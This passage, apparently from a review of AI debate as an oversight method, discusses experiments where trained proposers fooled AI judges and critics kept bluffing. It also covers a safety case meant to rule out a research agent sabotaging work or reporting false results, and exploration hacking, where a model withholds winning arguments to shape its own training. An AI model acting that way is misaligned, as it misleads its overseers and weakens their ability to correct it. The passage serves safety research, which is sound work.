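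Two other remedies failed at Google DeepMind. One was to show the judge two solutions and ask which was better. Training fooled the judge faster this way, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, even though seeing a right solution beside a wrong one could help expose the error. The other was to have the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

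A critic may also know the truth but be unable to convince the judge. The researchers found that a critic learned to judge solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict.

All the judges in these training experiments were AI models, and nearly all the tasks were mathematics, apart from the debates about stories. A human judge might dismiss a solution that claims the judge is already convinced, but might also believe a false claim that an AI judge would check. A judge can also work out a definite answer to a mathematics problem, but may have no comparable way to settle a dispute about whether a research plan is sensible.

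Like Irving and colleagues in 2018, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to give most of the verdicts in training. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The audits would need to continue throughout training, since a judge that passes at the start can fail later.

### From better training to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as the agent reporting false results. The agent would work in an isolated data centre, send back something like a research paper, and continue to train through debate while in use. The argument makes four claims:

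1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that share of wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that training stabilizes. They matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against one another, and neither role clearly improved after about 40% of the run. But two debaters can stabilize at mediocre play that neither has learned to improve on. A model might even avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and Kenton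 and colleagues did not try to.

The evidence that the game rewards correct answers is mixed. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic kept bluffing, and the safety case requires a game in which both debaters do best by being honest. The claim also depends on the judge making few systematic errors. Random errors should average out over a long training run, but both experiments with critics found systematic errors that a critic could exploit. Buhl and colleagues also have to assume that obfuscated arguments don't win, and critiques of at most 150 words about competition problems hardly test that assumption.

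Google DeepMind's results help most with the claim about continued training. If training continued while the system was in use and each update made the judge easier to fool, the training would cause the errors it was supposed to prevent. Debate kept accuracy stable over many training steps, as the safety case requires. However, the problems were all of the same kind, while a research agent would keep meeting new kinds.

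None of these experiments shows whether the setting can tolerate mistakes. That depends on how much harm one bad decision can do and how many such decisions the system can make before developers retrain it. If the payment software overcharges customers by at most $50 each and the developers correct it within 1,000 payments, the shop has to refund no more than $50,000. But if a mistake could publish every customer's card number, the shop can't tolerate even one. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster, and say that even there nobody could yet make a strong case from their sketch.
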